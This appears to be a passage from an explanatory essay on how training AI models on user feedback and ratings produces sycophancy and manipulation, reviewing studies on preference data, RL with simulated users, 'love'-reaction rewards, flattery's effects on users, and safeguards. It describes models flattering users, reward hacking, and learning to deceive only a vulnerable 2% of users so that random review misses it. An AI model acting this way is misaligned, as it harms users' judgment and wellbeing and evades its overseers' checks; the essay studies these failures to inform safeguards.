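A Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that people simply prefer agreement. The researchers separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three public human preference datasets. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. This difference was often largest where the user was right.

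But the collections differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries for a study of diverse values, it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one. This fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion, although the collections also differ in their topics and instructions. Any general taste for flattery may matter less than who gives the feedback and what the company asks them to judge.

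Sycophancy can also come from outside the preference data. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Learning which users to influence

If some users are easier to manipulate than others, training a model on user feedback can teach it to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used RL to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as a therapy-like conversation and a booking service. The models reliably learnt to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users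 were vulnerable, the models learnt to recognise and target them while behaving well towards everyone else.

The reward makes such targeting easy to miss. Suppose an honest reply earns a reward of 0.5 from every user, and a manipulative one earns 0.9 from vulnerable users but 0.1 from the rest.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.500 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.116 |
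| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 0.508 |

If a model manipulated every user, the result would be disastrous and any test could detect it. Manipulating only vulnerable users raises the average score by less than one point in a hundred, which looks like an ordinary small improvement. Reviewers who read 100 random conversations would see about two with vulnerable users, and 13% of the time they would see none.

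The users in this study were language models following instructions, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to target people, but not how often this happens in real products.

Meta has tested a related reward on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to predict whether a chatbot's response would receive a "love" reaction, then using that prediction as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, love reactions rose by 28%. Han and colleagues encountered reward hacking and warn that the objectives need careful balancing. A love reaction is weak evidence that an answer was correct, and making the tone warmer is probably an easier way to get one than improving the answer.

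### What flattery does to users

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, that tested whether they do. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. Half used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as readily as commercial models do, and half used one that didn't. In the other, participants read a single reply about somebody else's conflict.

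| Effect of the flattering model | Reading a reply | Discussing a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |

In both experiments, participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on ratings or returning users would therefore have rewarded the model that left people less willing to apologise or make amends. People may have been less willing partly because the flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

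The participants reported what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised or returned to the chatbot. The conflicts were also fairly minor by design. Still, one short conversation affected both quality ratings and judgment in the same people, which is strong evidence that satisfaction and benefit can move in opposite directions.

It is less clear how much of this applies to specialised products. Someone who asks Fin about a refund gains little from flattery and will find out whether the money arrives. A companion app is much closer to the experiment, since its users discuss their feelings and relationships and may never learn what different advice would have led to.

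### The case for counting returning customers

Companies have good reasons to use these signals anyway. Customers eventually leave a product that keeps failing them, so those who return month after month are evidence that it is worth something. Retention can also reflect problems that no grader was designed to detect. In advertising, Jiang and colleagues at Meta point out that thousands of people effectively rate each ad's text by clicking or not clicking, far more than any company could pay to read it.

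Explicit ratings are also scarce. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) names limited user feedback as an obstacle to improving an internal assistant at NVIDIA, even though the assistant serves over 30,000 employees. The few people who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, whereas data on who returns covers every user.

This case is strongest when the person who returns is the one the model serves and can tell whether it helped. Fin's paying customer is a business, but the person asking for help is someone else. The business may renew its contract because Fin saves it money, even if some of the people asking for help are giving up. Similarly, Facebook's advertisers are the customers of a tool that writes text for other people to read.

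Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that retention goals and usage-based prices reward a company for continued conversation even when a person would be better off with less of it. Intercom charges per resolved case, so it earns nothing extra from a longer conversation, but it has a reason to count a case as resolved when the customer stops replying. Retention can still be a useful measure under either way of charging, but both are reasons to check it against something the company isn't paid for.

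### Which safeguards have worked

Airbnb has the best evidence for a safeguard in a specialised product. It kept only the replies that staff had adopted, and also tested a language-model filter to remove examples that ignored instructions or contradicted what the employee had told the customer. The filter removed 34.5% of the reply-writing model's training examples. Citation correctness rose from 0.112 to 0.131, and helpfulness did not change significantly. Both tests used recorded cases, so they show that filtering improves the model's sourcing but not that customers got better help.

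Filters are less reliable against manipulation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove problematic outputs from the training data, and also tried mixing in ordinary safety training. Each method helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by teaching the model subtler forms of manipulation.

A company can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement: log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ s. In the example with the charming responses, this penalty is about 1.76 at s = 1 and would hold agreement at 20%. They didn't test this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several responses. The method depends on a detector that can recognise agreement with a false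 claim, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

Intercom's comparison of hard and soft resolutions is sensible and easy to run, but the company hasn't published a case in which the comparison stopped a bad model. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update, but only after the public had used it for three days. Its testers had noticed something wrong before the release, so the company might have avoided the episode if it had delayed the update because of their doubts.

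Anderson and colleagues go further and propose an optional mode that companies would train and evaluate on long-term outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. Users would choose between an assistant that follows instructions and one that challenges them, and could overrule its objections. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Like bug reports for code, these outcomes take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to a cause.
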